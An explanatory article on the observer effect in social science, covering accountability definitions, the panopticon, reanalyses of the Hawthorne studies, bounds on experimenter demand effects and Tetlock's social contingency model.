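# The observer effect in social science: how knowing that a choice will be reviewed changes the choice

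## What changes when a decision-maker knows the choice will be reviewed

In social science, the observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by the belief that someone is watching or will review it. It matters to anyone who has to infer everyday behaviour from behaviour under scrutiny, such as a bank that checks its lending, a ministry that inspects schools, a psychologist who studies volunteers in a laboratory, or a company that tests an AI system before releasing it. One version, in which people behave differently because they are taking part in a study, is loosely called the Hawthorne effect.

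Suppose a loan officer at a small bank branch can approve loans up to a certain size on her own. A baker applies for money to buy a second oven. His file holds two years of accounts, a quote from the oven's maker and a credit report with one missed payment. She reads the papers for twenty minutes, writes "sound business, approve" and approves the loan, knowing that nobody else will open the file. A month later, the branch manager announces that a supervisor will read every file from now on, and an application much like the baker's arrives.

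A loan officer who knows her decision will be reviewed may act differently in several ways. She may put in more effort, spending an hour on the application instead of twenty minutes. She may look at other evidence, for instance by calling the applicant's landlord or asking about a missed payment. She may turn down a loan she would have approved. Or she may spend the same twenty minutes on the same papers and approve the loan as before, but write a full page of reasons instead of three words.

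These changes can occur separately, and each can mean different things. An officer may spend an extra forty minutes checking the accounts or polishing the written reasons. An officer may refuse a loan because of something the landlord said, or because a refused loan can't default. The supervisor sees only the file, and may not be able to tell from it whether the officer thought hard or only wrote well.

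Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) wrote in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that having to account for oneself can affect both what people think, meaning the beliefs and preferences they express, and how they think, meaning the reasoning underneath. Later writers have kept this distinction. In the loan case, effort and the search for evidence belong to how the officer thinks. The decision and the page of reasons are harder to place, because what people express may differ from what they believe. The officer may have come to think that the loan is risky, or she may only have written that it is.

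### Observation, review, justification demand and accountability

The supervisor's arrival changes more than one thing about the officer's situation. Small variations of the case pull the parts away from each other.

*Observation* means that a person or a device watches or records what someone does. Suppose a bank puts a camera over a loan officer's desk for insurance, and she knows nobody ever looks at the recordings. The camera observes her, but no one judges her loans or will ask her about them.

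*Review* means examining a decision and judging it. Suppose head office rescores a hundred old files to test a new credit formula, without telling the officers who decided them. Head office has reviewed their decisions, even though nobody watched the officers decide or required reasons, and the officers never expected to answer for their choices.

A *justification demand* is a requirement to give reasons for a choice, whether or not a penalty depends on them. Suppose a bank officer cannot close a file until she has typed something into a box marked "reasons", and every officer in the branch knows that nobody reads the box. She must still give reasons, and doing so might still affect her thinking.

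*Accountability* is the expectation of having to explain or justify one's judgement to someone who can approve or disapprove. Suppose a loan officer misreads a circular meant for another branch and believes that the regional manager will telephone her about each loan she approves. She works out what she will say to the manager, even though there is no camera, nobody opens her files and no rule requires her to write anything.

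Whether that last officer is accountable depends on the definition. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treated accountability as a social relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The officer has no such relation with the regional manager, so by this definition she is wrong to think she is accountable. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, examined felt accountability, a person's own perception of being answerable, and by that definition she is accountable. Bovens wanted to establish whether European officials are in fact subject to accountability, which requires a relation that an outsider can map. Felt accountability is the relevant sense for the observer effect, because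 explaining why the officer spent an hour on a file requires knowing what she expected.

Bovens argued that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A bank could post all its lending decisions on a public website, and its officers would still have no one to answer to. The reasons box falls short of accountability in a different way. The opening chapter of *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divides the relationship into three steps: the actor gives reasons to a forum, the forum may question and judge, and consequences may follow. An officer typing into the box performs only part of the first step, because no forum receives the reasons.

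The officer can also expect to be judged without expecting to explain herself. If the supervisor marked each file out of ten and never spoke to her, she would expect an evaluation, but she would not be accountable under Hall and colleagues' definition, which requires a belief that one might have to give an explanation. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) distinguished another component, identifiability, which is whether the audience can trace the work to the person who did it. If the supervisor marked files that carried numbers instead of names, the officer would expect a judgement of the loan but not of herself.

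Researchers disagree somewhat about whether accountability requires a possible penalty or reward. Bovens and Hall and colleagues both include possible consequences in the definition. Sedikides and colleagues defined accountability as the expectation of having to explain, justify and defend one's evaluations of one's own work to an audience, and the audience in their study had no power over what happened to the participants. These definitions are closer than they seem, because Bovens counted informal consequences, including simply having to give an account in front of television cameras. If public discomfort counts, a supervisor's visible disappointment presumably does too, as does disapproval from an audience with no other power over the person being judged.

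In the loan case, an officer whose decisions are not reviewed may still hold herself to high standards and feel guilty when she falls short of them. Hall and colleagues noted that the audience evaluating a decision may include the person who made it, although other writers prefer to call this responsibility and reserve the word accountability for answering to someone else. Removing the supervisor takes away the outside audience but leaves whatever standards the officer sets for herself.

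### Why the belief matters and not the review itself

The misread circular changed behaviour even though no review took place. A review can also take place without changing the decisions under review. If the supervisor reads the files secretly at night, the officer decides each loan as she would have done alone. He can still cancel a loan afterwards, which changes what the bank does but not how she made the decision. His reading can affect her next file only when he comes to her with a complaint and she realises that he has been reading.

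Hall and colleagues credited Tetlock with the view that accountability is "a state of mind, rather than a state of affairs". They wrote that the mere possibility of an evaluation is enough to make a person feel accountable. They also pointed out that people under the same formal arrangements can perceive them differently. For example, two officers in the same bank branch might hear the same announcement about reviews, and one might conclude that the supervisor studies every line while the other concludes that he signs the files without reading them.

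The best-known attempt to build something on this principle is the panopticon, a circular building with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Jeremy Bentham described it in *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a series of letters he wrote from Russia in 1786–87. His brother had devised the building, and Bentham thought it would serve for prisons, factories, hospitals and schools. Ideally, he reasoned, the inspector would watch every inmate at every moment. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was for each inmate to have reason to think himself watched, have no way of finding out otherwise, and so "conceive himself to be so".

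Much of Bentham's design keeps inmates from finding out whether they are being watched. Blinds cover the windows of the inspector's lodge. Light passing straight through the lodge would show whether anyone was inside, so Bentham divided the room with partitions. An open door in a partition would let the light through again, so he split each partition in two and set the halves a door's width apart. He also proposed a thin tin speaking tube from each cell to the lodge, partly so that no prisoner could tell when the inspector was busy with another.

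Actual review affects behaviour because it maintains the belief that choices will be reviewed. Bentham wrote that the plan's basic advantage was the inspector's apparent presence everywhere *combined with* the great ease of his real presence. The loan officer shows why both are needed. If months pass and the supervisor never mentions anything from her files, she will start to suspect that he does not read them, and her old habits may return.

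Her belief can also vary in degree. She may be certain that the supervisor will read a given file, or she may put the chance at one in ten. Comparing "reviewed" with "not reviewed" simplifies this to two cases.

### The observation gap

To say how large an observer effect is, one has to pick something to measure. Call it *Y*. For the loan officer *Y* could be the minutes she spends on a file, the number of documents she opens, the length of her written reasons, or the decision itself, scored 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The *observation gap* is then

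$$E[Y \mid \text{believes reviewed}] - E[Y \mid \text{believes not reviewed}]$$

where *E* stands for the average and the vertical bar means "given that". In words, it is average behaviour when people believe that someone will review them, minus average behaviour when they believe that nobody will, on the same cases.

Suppose the bank randomly divides 200 similar applications into two piles of 100. It tells the officer that the supervisor will read everything in one pile and nothing in the other, and she believes it. She approves 60 applications in the pile she expects him to read and 70 in the other, so the observation gap for approvals is minus 10 percentage points. If she spends 50 minutes per file in the pile she expects him to read and 20 in the other, the gap for time is plus 30 minutes.

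The phrase "on the same cases" matters because if the bank had sent the supervisor only the largest loans, the officer might have refused more of them simply because large loans are riskier. Subtracting one result from the other would then have mixed the effect of loan size with the effect of the supervisor. The coin toss makes the two piles alike on average, which is the closest the bank can get to using the same cases, since the officer cannot decide one application twice with a fresh mind. The bank also needs to check what she believes. If she suspects that the supervisor will read some of the "unread" pile anyway, she still decides those applications with some expectation of review, and the bank's figure will probably understate the difference that review makes.

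Review can change the officer's choices even when the gap in approval rates is zero. She might approve 70 applications in each pile but favour applicants with long, tidy accounts when she expects a review and promising newcomers when she does not. It therefore helps to measure several things at once. If she spends the same time, opens as many documents and approves each kind of applicant at the same rate in both piles, but the length of her written reasons differs greatly, then the supervisor has probably changed the paperwork and little else.

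A nonzero gap also does not show which behaviour is better, or whether the officer was more careful under review or only putting on a performance. The ten approvals that disappeared may have been loans that would have gone unpaid, or good loans that were awkward to explain. To decide between these, the bank needs a separate standard, such as repayment, and even that is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of the psychological literature, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) also left the direction open, asking under what conditions accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or leaves them unchanged. What the supervisor asks about may be one such condition, since answering for how one reached a decision is a different task from answering for how the loan turned out.

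Two other ideas have similar names. Observer bias is an error by the observer, as when a supervisor who likes the officer overlooks mistakes in her files, even though the officer's behaviour has not changed. The observer effect in physics is a change in the thing measured, caused by measuring it, as when a pressure gauge lets a little air out of a tyre. It does not depend on anyone believing they are being observed.

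Two questions about the loan officer remain, and they recur wherever people know that someone will check their work. The first is whether review changes how people think or only what they say. Her page of reasons is not enough by itself to settle this, because she could have written it while making up her mind or after she had already done so. The second is what anyone can learn from reviewed behaviour about unreviewed behaviour. A bank whose supervisor reads every file, and whose officers know it, has plenty of data on reviewed decisions and none on unreviewed ones. If it withdraws the supervisor because the files look good, it is relying on the quality of unreviewed decisions, which it has never measured.

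## Knowing that one is being studied

A researcher who visits a bank branch to study lending usually has no say over the loan officer's work, yet the officer may still work differently during the visit. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory where experimenters studied the workers. The factory's records do not support the story, told in many textbooks, that the workers produced more whatever the experimenters did to them. Later studies have found effects ranging from none to very large.

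### The lighting trials and the relay room

The Hawthorne works, just outside Chicago, made telephone equipment for AT&T and employed roughly 35,000 people in the 1920s. In 1924 its owner, Western Electric, agreed to help a National Research Council committee find out whether better lighting makes workers more productive. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) reconstructed the lighting trials from records that most scholars thought no longer existed.

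The trials ran until April 1927 in departments where women wound coils and assembled relays, the switches used in telephone exchanges. The normal artificial lighting gave 4 foot-candles. A foot-candle is roughly the light a candle casts on a surface one foot away. During the first winter the experimenters varied the lighting between 4 and 36 foot-candles in three rooms. They stopped for the summer of 1925 and resumed in February 1926 in only one room. Finally they moved the women from that room to one with blacked-out windows and lowered the artificial light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, which they kept for one day. Staff made every change on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, and the women learned about it on Monday morning.

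*Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) repeats two anecdotes from Roethlisberger and Dickson's official account of the research, published in 1939. In one, two willing workers kept up their output in light no brighter than moonlight. In the other, an electrician pretended to change the lighting but only swapped the bulbs for identical ones, and the women told him whether they preferred the old light or the new. The second anecdote is about what people believe the experimenter has done, but it covers only their comments, not their output.

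In April 1927 the company began the Relay Assembly Test Room experiment, the source of most of the later legend. Five women assembled relays in a separate room, and the researchers or the company changed their working conditions over 270 weeks, divided into 24 periods. The women got two five-minute breaks a day, then two of ten minutes, then six short ones. For a few weeks they went home half an hour early. Later they worked five days a week instead of five and a half, then went back to the longer week with no scheduled breaks, then got breaks again. By the early 1930s some of the changes, including shorter weeks, were due to the Depression.

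Moving to the test room also changed many things at once. The women had fans in summer, fewer types of relay to assemble, more freedom to talk and an observer who took over part of the supervisor's job. From week 8 their piece rate depended on the output of their group of five instead of the whole plant's. In January 1928 the company replaced two of the women, probably because they were holding back their output. Those two had averaged about 52 relays an hour, while their replacements averaged about 70 and 73 over the following years. Some of that difference may reflect general improvement, but replacing slow workers with fast ones would raise a group's output even if nobody were watching.

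According to *The Hawthorne defect*, an article on the studies' reputation, the researchers secretly monitored the five women for two weeks at their ordinary benches before moving them. This measurement could have served as the unobserved half of an observation gap, but the women learned of the study at about the same time as they got a new room and a new observer, and new pay followed within weeks. Subtracting the covert figure from the later ones therefore mixes the effect of knowing about the study with the effects of the other changes.

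### How the textbook story arose

Jones traced the name "Hawthorne effect" to John French, who used it in a 1953 chapter on field experiments. French wrote that careful studies had linked the women's rising output only to their special social position and treatment. He did not identify these studies, and the one account he cited, by Roethlisberger and Dickson, contains no statistics beyond correlations between pairs of variables.

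Later textbooks made the story neater. Ruch and Zimbardo told students in 1971 that productivity rose no matter what the researchers did. In 1982 Blalock and Blalock added a final check in which the experimenters brought back the poor lighting, took away the rest breaks and incentive pay, and still saw output rise. Their version combines the lighting trials with the relay room, which were separate experiments. In Jones's data, the group pay stays in force from week 8 to the end. The researchers did take away the scheduled breaks and the shorter week in period 12. T. N. Whitehead, who published a study of the room in 1938, found that the group's output then ran about 4% below its trend.

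Whitehead had also concluded that most changes in output did not coincide with changes in conditions, so a correction was in print 15 years before French coined the term. According to Scientific American's *The Hawthorne effect*, Henry Landsberger traced the effect to "the bias of the creators" in 1958. Neither did much to slow the story's spread. It appealed to managers because it implied that paying attention to employees matters more than improving their conditions.

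### What the reanalyses found

Franke and Kaul (1978) published the first statistical analysis of the relay room, *The Hawthorne Experiments*, half a century after the experiment began. They calculated that the recorded experimental variables accounted for about 90% of the variation in output, which would leave little for unrecorded changes in morale to explain. But many of those variables changed together over the five years, and this kind of calculation can attribute one variable's effect to another. Critics also objected that Franke and Kaul treated the removal of the two women as a measure of managerial discipline.

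Jones tested the textbook claim more directly by looking for a jump in output whenever conditions changed. He first counted only the 24 weeks that opened a new period, then all 88 weeks in which any recorded condition changed. On the first count, each of the five core workers produced slightly less in the week of a change than in the week before. The first worker's output, for example, fell from 70.3 relays an hour to 69.6, and to 68.9 a week later.

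A new rest break might itself lower output and so hide a Hawthorne effect. Jones therefore allowed for rest time, repairs, illness, faulty materials and heat waves reported in the *Chicago Tribune*, then checked whether output still stood out in the weeks when conditions changed. It did not, and the remaining differences were mostly small and included both increases and decreases. He concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect in the room.

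Jones's tests compared weeks with a change to weeks without one. The women knew about the study in both, so the tests would miss any extra effort they made throughout the five years because researchers were studying them. Jones acknowledged this. If the effect is defined that way, the whole experiment is a single observation with no control group, and the data cannot show whether the effect occurred. Jones added, correctly, that the standard accounts had never defined the effect this way, but this definition is the closest to an observer effect.

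The lighting records offer a better test because the experimenters started and stopped. Levitt and List found the data in a library in Milwaukee and an archive in Boston, and read the numbers off old graphs. In the first winter, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then slipped back after the experimenters paused in April. That year's data alone would suggest a Hawthorne effect, but in the second round output rose in all three rooms even though only one took part. When that round paused for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, as it had the summer before. The company kept measuring output in one room, where it peaked in late 1927, months after the experiments had ended.

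The daily figures are also evidence against the legend. Output rose equally sharply on Mondays whether or not the experimenters had changed the lights, because the women always produced very little on Saturdays.

Levitt and List called the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", but they found two weaker signs of an effect. One was that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, after allowing for time trends, weather and the amount of light. This estimate rests mainly on comparing the room that stayed in the experiment with the two that left, and it disappears once the calculation also allows for differences between particular months in particular rooms. Either the effect built up slowly or the room that stayed was improving for some other reason. The company also kept recording output in the two rooms that had left, and if the women there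 still thought they were part of the study, the comparison understates the effect.

The other sign came from a new test that compared workers' responses to artificial light and daylight. They knew that the experimenters controlled the lamps but not the sun, so if they were responding to the experiment, they should have reacted more to artificial light. They did react slightly more to it. A typical change in artificial light (one standard deviation) raised output by less than 1%, while daylight made no detectable difference.

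### How large the effect is in later studies

Education researchers worried about the Hawthorne effect for decades and built controls for it into their experiments. When a school tries out a new reading programme, its pupils get new materials and extra attention, and they may know they are in an experiment. To separate these influences from the programme itself, the researchers give a second group of pupils some equally novel activity and leave a third group alone. The difference between the second and third groups is supposed to be the Hawthorne effect.

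Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1989), in *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments*, collected 86 studies with Hawthorne control groups, many of them unpublished, and could compute effects for 38. The programmes being tested raised results by a weighted average of 0.20 standard deviations over no treatment, while the Hawthorne groups gained 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.08). This is good evidence against a large general Hawthorne effect in classrooms.

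The 38 studies are weaker evidence about the effect of knowing that one is being studied. Thirty of them matched the pupils' activity or the attention they received, and only eight were mainly about awareness of taking part. The average effect in those eight was 0.05, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.19, so the effect of awareness could be nearly as large as that of the programmes themselves.

Most of the newer evidence comes from health research. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) identified 19 studies up to January 2012 that were designed to detect the effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind. In some studies, researchers watched people or told them about the study, while in others they only asked people about their own behaviour.

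The review gave its results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 people would attend a screening test when nobody was studying them, the review's overall odds ratio of 1.17 would raise that to about 54. The average from five randomised trials, 1.06, would raise it to between 51 and 52. The confidence interval for those trials includes 1, so they are consistent with no effect. Four observational studies gave a larger average, 1.29, which would raise it to about 56.

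The trials may have found a smaller effect for reasons other than their more rigorous design, because they also studied different people. The observational studies all concerned health workers, while the pooled trials mostly concerned patients and other members of the public. Watching a nurse at work may have more effect than sending a patient a questionnaire. However, three further studies of health professionals did use control groups, and none of them found an effect. McCambridge and colleagues thought the results were too mixed to tell them much about the size of the effect or what produces it.

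Hand washing in hospitals comes closest to a direct measurement of the observation gap, because hospitals can compare what staff do in front of an auditor with what they do when unaware of one. In *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020) found nine eligible studies, with effects from −6.9% to 65.3%. A negative figure means staff followed the rules less often when they knew they were being observed. One study in intensive care found an effect of 4.2%, and another in transplant units found 16.4%. Effects also differed between wards in the same hospital. In the two studies that estimated how long the effect lasted, it appeared to be temporary.

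A hospital that publishes hand-hygiene rates may report figures that are far too high if a visible auditor collected them. The gap also varies too much for one hospital to use another's correction. Subtracting 16 points from every ward's score would make the intensive care unit's rate too low and leave the rate too high on a ward with a gap of 60.

### Why the estimates scatter

The results vary partly because researchers use one name for different treatments. A nurse with an auditor at the bedside knows exactly when she is being watched, while a patient who fills in a questionnaire may forget about it by the afternoon. The questionnaire can also change behavior without making the patient feel watched, because a question about cancer screening may be the first thing that has made the patient think about screening. McCambridge and colleagues raised this possibility for two of the studies in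 their review.

People also need to know which way to change their behaviour. Every nurse knows that the auditor wants to see clean hands. The review also included a study of teenage smoking, where it was much less clear what the pupils thought was normal or what the researchers hoped to find. Even people who know what the observer wants may have little room to improve. A ward where staff already wash their hands on 95 of 100 occasions can gain at most 5 percentage points, whereas a ward at 30 can gain 70.

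If staff get used to an auditor, a study that records only the first hour will find a larger gap than one that lasts a month. The comparison group may not be entirely unobserved either. Patients in an "unobserved" group have often signed a consent form, and nurses who know that their hospital runs covert audits may suspect one at any time. Both would shrink the measured gap, as would the loan officer's doubts about the "unread" pile. Nine hand-hygiene studies, or 19 across all subjects, are too few to tell how much each of these factors contributes.

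### Guessing what the researcher wants

People who know they are in a study can infer from cues what it is about and how the researcher expects them to act. Psychologists call these cues *demand characteristics*. The usual reference is Martin Orne's 1962 work, which de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) cite in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* for the concern that participants try to work out the experimenter's aim and act accordingly. If they do, an experiment can confirm its hypothesis because the participants guessed it.

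Adair and colleagues suspected that the education studies should have controlled for what pupils believed about the experiment's purpose, rather than for their knowledge that they were in one. A pupil who knows she is in an experiment but has no idea what it is meant to show has no particular reason to do better or worse. Once she forms a theory about its purpose, even a mistaken one, she has a reason to change how she performs.

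People who know they are being studied may change their behavior because they want to help the researcher or because they fear making a bad impression. These motives can push the same person in opposite directions. In the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, a participant receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Suppose he suspects that the researcher wants to show that people are selfish. He will keep more than he otherwise would if he wants the study to succeed, but give more if he is afraid of looking mean.

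Helpful and anxious participants also require different remedies. Hiding the hypothesis makes it harder for helpful participants to tell what the experimenter wants, but anxious participants still know that generosity looks better than greed. Anonymity protects anxious participants from being judged, but it doesn't stop helpful ones from trying to produce the result they think is wanted. Experiments on anonymity in games of this kind have given mixed results, and George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that participants may treat elaborate anonymity as a further hint about what the experimenter wants.

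### Putting limits on demand effects

Researchers cannot see what participants have guessed, so de Quidt and colleagues proposed measuring demand by increasing it. They start from the participant's *natural action*, meaning what he would do if he had no wish to please the experimenter.

In one example, a participant has $10 and would naturally give $4, whether or not the recipient knows that someone is making this choice. When the recipient knows, the participant guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient does not know, he guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter therefore measures an effect of $5, although the true effect is zero. Random assignment does not remove this error, because the difference between the two versions is what prompts the participant's guess.

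Suppose the experimenter runs each version with two more groups. She tells one that she expects people who see these instructions to give more than they normally would, and tells the other that she expects them to give less. The figures for these added groups are invented.

| Average amount given, in dollars | Recipient knows | Recipient does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Told "we expect less" | 3.60 | 0.00 |
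| Told nothing | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Told "we expect more" | 5.20 | 4.30 |
| Natural action (hidden from the experimenter) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The two messages give a lower and an upper limit for the natural action in each version: 3.60 to 5.20 when the recipient knows, and 0 to 4.30 when he does not. To get limits for the *effect* of the recipient's knowing, the experimenter combines the extremes. Writing *a*⁻ for the average after the "less" message and *a*⁺ for the average after the "more" message,

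$$a^-_{\text{knows}} - a^+_{\text{does not}} \;\le\; \text{true effect} \;\le\; a^+_{\text{knows}} - a^-_{\text{does not}}$$

which here gives 3.60 − 4.30 = −0.70 at the bottom and 5.20 − 0 = 5.20 at the top. The range includes zero, so the experimenter has to accept that the participants' guesses might account for the whole 5-dollar difference. Had both limits been well above zero, she could have ruled that out.

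The method needs some assumptions, which a simple model makes explicit. A participant who chooses an amount *a* gets satisfaction

$$U(a) = v(a) + a \cdot \varphi \cdot E[h]$$

Here *v*(*a*) is what the participant gets from the choice itself, and *φ* is how much he cares about pleasing the experimenter. *E*[*h*] is his belief about what she wants, ranging from −1 (he is certain she wants a low amount) to 1 (he is certain she wants a high one). If he doesn't care, or has no idea whether she wants a low or high amount, the last term is zero and he takes his natural action. The explicit message moves his belief in a known direction. The limits contain the natural action as long as *φ* is not negative and he finds the message at least as informative as the cues already in the experiment. The second condition may fail if he has learned to distrust experimenters' statements.

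A participant with a negative *φ* would do the opposite of what the experimenter asks. Such people seem to be rare. In their *Online Appendix*, de Quidt and colleagues counted 7 among 266 participants in the dictator game and 16 among 247 in a game about risky investment.

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. After a mild message ("we expect..."), the groups told to go high and low differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. If the amounts people give had a standard deviation of 2.50 dollars, that difference would be about 33 cents. A stronger message told participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less than usual. The average difference was then 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.50 dollars on the same assumption. People can therefore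 change their choices considerably to please a researcher who asks them to. The researchers argued that ordinary experiments give much fainter hints than either message, so the effect of the mild one is already a cautious upper limit on how much such hints change choices. That seems reasonable for a short online task, though nobody can observe the hints directly.

Researchers can reliably detect that a treatment changes behaviour even when they can't reliably measure the level of that behaviour. Paying people for effort made them work harder, and this conclusion held even with the strong messages, because the bounds on the effect of pay still excluded zero.

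### Do participants really go along?

Survey experiments show even less sign of demand effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known designs with over 12,000 participants. In one, respondents judged job applicants whose names suggested different races, and in another they read about a welfare recipient whose circumstances varied. Telling randomly chosen participants what the experiment was meant to show did not change the treatment effects. Even offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not consistently produce demand effects.

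Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand changes the *difference* between answers to two versions of a survey, while de Quidt and colleagues also measured how much it shifts the answers themselves. If everyone gives a slightly more tolerant answer to please the researcher, answers to both versions shift together and the difference stays the same. To distort the difference, participants would have to work out what people in the other version saw and adjust their own answers to suit, and they are unlikely to make that effort for a small fee.

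*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that demand effects look small because online participants hardly read what is in front of them. Inattention would weaken both the demand messages and the treatments. It cannot be the whole explanation, because de Quidt and colleagues' strong message did affect online participants, who must have read it. But it is a good reason not to assume that demand effects are also small among people who are paying close attention to whoever is studying them.

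*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher test, in which the researchers tried to spoil their own result. People usually overpay for a small chance of winning and underpay for a large one. In the main sample of 236 undergraduates, participants offered an average of $1.87 for a one-in-ten chance of $10, which is worth $1 on average, and $6.33 for a nine-in-ten chance, which is worth $9. The researchers then asked one group, as a favour, to choose lower amounts and another to choose higher ones, and compared the first group's offers for the small chance with the second group's offers for the large one. The first group's offers were still $0.74 too high, and the second group's were still $2.89 too low.

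None of the directional results the researchers tested disappeared or reversed, either among the students or in two online samples. The researchers could create a false result only in the larger online samples, and only where the true effect was zero. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem in practice.

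This is reassuring about economics experiments with small stakes and surveys that people answer alone. Outside such settings there is very little evidence. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, found just seven studies that had set out to measure the effect on behaviour, and only one of them was an experiment. They recommended that researchers stop using the term "demand characteristics" without qualification. The bounding method also cannot measure the effect of knowing that one is in a study, because everyone in those experiments knew it, including the people who got no message. That knowledge can change behaviour even when people make no guess about the hypothesis, as when a nurse washes her hands because an auditor is standing there.

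### What the label can explain

McCambridge and colleagues wrote in their 2014 review that people probably use the term "Hawthorne effect" most often to explain a disappointing result after the fact. Suppose a clinic tests a leaflet meant to reduce drinking. Half the volunteers get the leaflet, half get nothing, and both groups report drinking less. The researchers conclude that being in the study made everyone cut down and that this hid the leaflet's benefit.

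When volunteers in a study report drinking less, the reason might be that they know they are being studied. But people may volunteer when their drinking is at its worst and then return to normal without help. Their drinking may also have fallen because the study began at Christmas and ended in February. Detailed questions about drinking may have made them think about their health, which is an effect of the study but not of feeling watched. Or they may be drinking as much as ever and reporting less. Calling the change a "Hawthorne effect" does not distinguish between the last two explanations or rule out the first two.

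The label is most useful as a warning that people may behave differently in a study than outside it. It does not give the size or direction of the difference, and the hand-hygiene figures show how wrong a borrowed estimate could be. It also does not identify what the person was responding to. The loan officer might change her habits for a visiting researcher out of curiosity, helpfulness or embarrassment. When her supervisor starts reading the files, she also has to expect questions about her decisions, and in an inspection she may face a penalty. There is therefore little reason to assume that a figure from one of these situations holds in another.

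To measure the observation gap, the clinic could use existing medical records to estimate drinking among similar people who do not know about the study. The Hawthorne researchers could have given a second group of relay assemblers the same pay and breaks and secretly recorded its output, as they had secretly recorded the first group's for two weeks.

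## Expecting to explain a judgement to someone else

A loan officer who expects her supervisor to question her about a loan will prepare for the conversation. How she prepares depends on whether she knows his views and whether she has already made the decision. If she knows that he distrusts bakeries, she can refuse a baker's application and expect no awkward questions. If he is new and she doesn't know his views, she has to think of objections that anyone might raise. If she has already approved the loan, she will probably look for reasons why she was right.

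Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, built his *social contingency model* around these situations. Hall and colleagues considered it by far the most influential theory in research on felt accountability.

The model assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think harder than they must. When they know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the model predicts *conformity*, because adopting the audience's view saves effort. When they don't know what the audience thinks, it predicts *pre-emptive self-criticism*, in which people think through the objections various critics might raise before settling on a judgement. When they have already committed themselves, a change of mind could make them look weak, so the model predicts *defensive bolstering*, in which people think of reasons why the position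 they took was right.

Each prediction had some earlier support, and Tetlock and colleagues wanted to reconcile the findings. Negotiators who expect to justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, probably because those people want them to look tough. In other experiments, people who expected to explain themselves paid more attention to evidence against their first impressions. Fox and Staw found in 1979 that decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

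People can also mix these strategies. The officer might guess what her new supervisor thinks, lean a little in that direction, and still work through the objections in case she has guessed wrong.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested all three predictions in one experiment. They asked 325 participants for their opinions on four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on making and deploying new nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

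The researchers randomly varied the audience. Some participants had no audience, and the experimenter told them that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers, which were confidential and untraceable. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. Some of them learned nothing about this person's views. The rest learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative, and where he or she stood on policies like the four in the study.

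The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts about each issue, and then rated the policies on scales such as "unfair" to "fair". The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. Everyone who had an audience knew about it from the start, so the order changed only whether they had already stated a position when they wrote. Participants believed that their partner would see the ratings but that the written thoughts would stay confidential.

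The researchers scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity* on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many distinct sides of a question the writer recognises (differentiation) and how far the writer connects them (integration). One participant called capital punishment barbaric, cited the commandment against killing, and could not see why some people found this hard to understand. That answer scored 1 because it presented only one side of the question.

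Another participant began "I'm of two minds on this issue", then wrote that some crimes deserve execution but that imperfect courts might execute an innocent person. This answer scored 3 because the writer sees two sides but does nothing to settle between them. Nobody scored 7, but one answer that scored 5 explained that people disagree because some take the victims' point of view and others the criminals'. It then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt.

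The score does not depend on which side the writer takes, so a one-sided defence of the death penalty would also have scored 1. Two people scored the texts, and one did not know the hypotheses or which group a text came from. Their scores correlated at 0.87, and where they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the person without that knowledge.

The table gives the average for each group. Both measures run from 1 to 7, and a higher rating means a more liberal stand.

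| Audience | Complexity, writing first | Complexity, rating first | Stand, writing first | Stand, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote before taking a stand, those who knew nothing about their partner's views wrote the most complex thoughts, as the model predicts. They scored 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for people with no audience, and also scored higher than people who expected a liberal or conservative partner.

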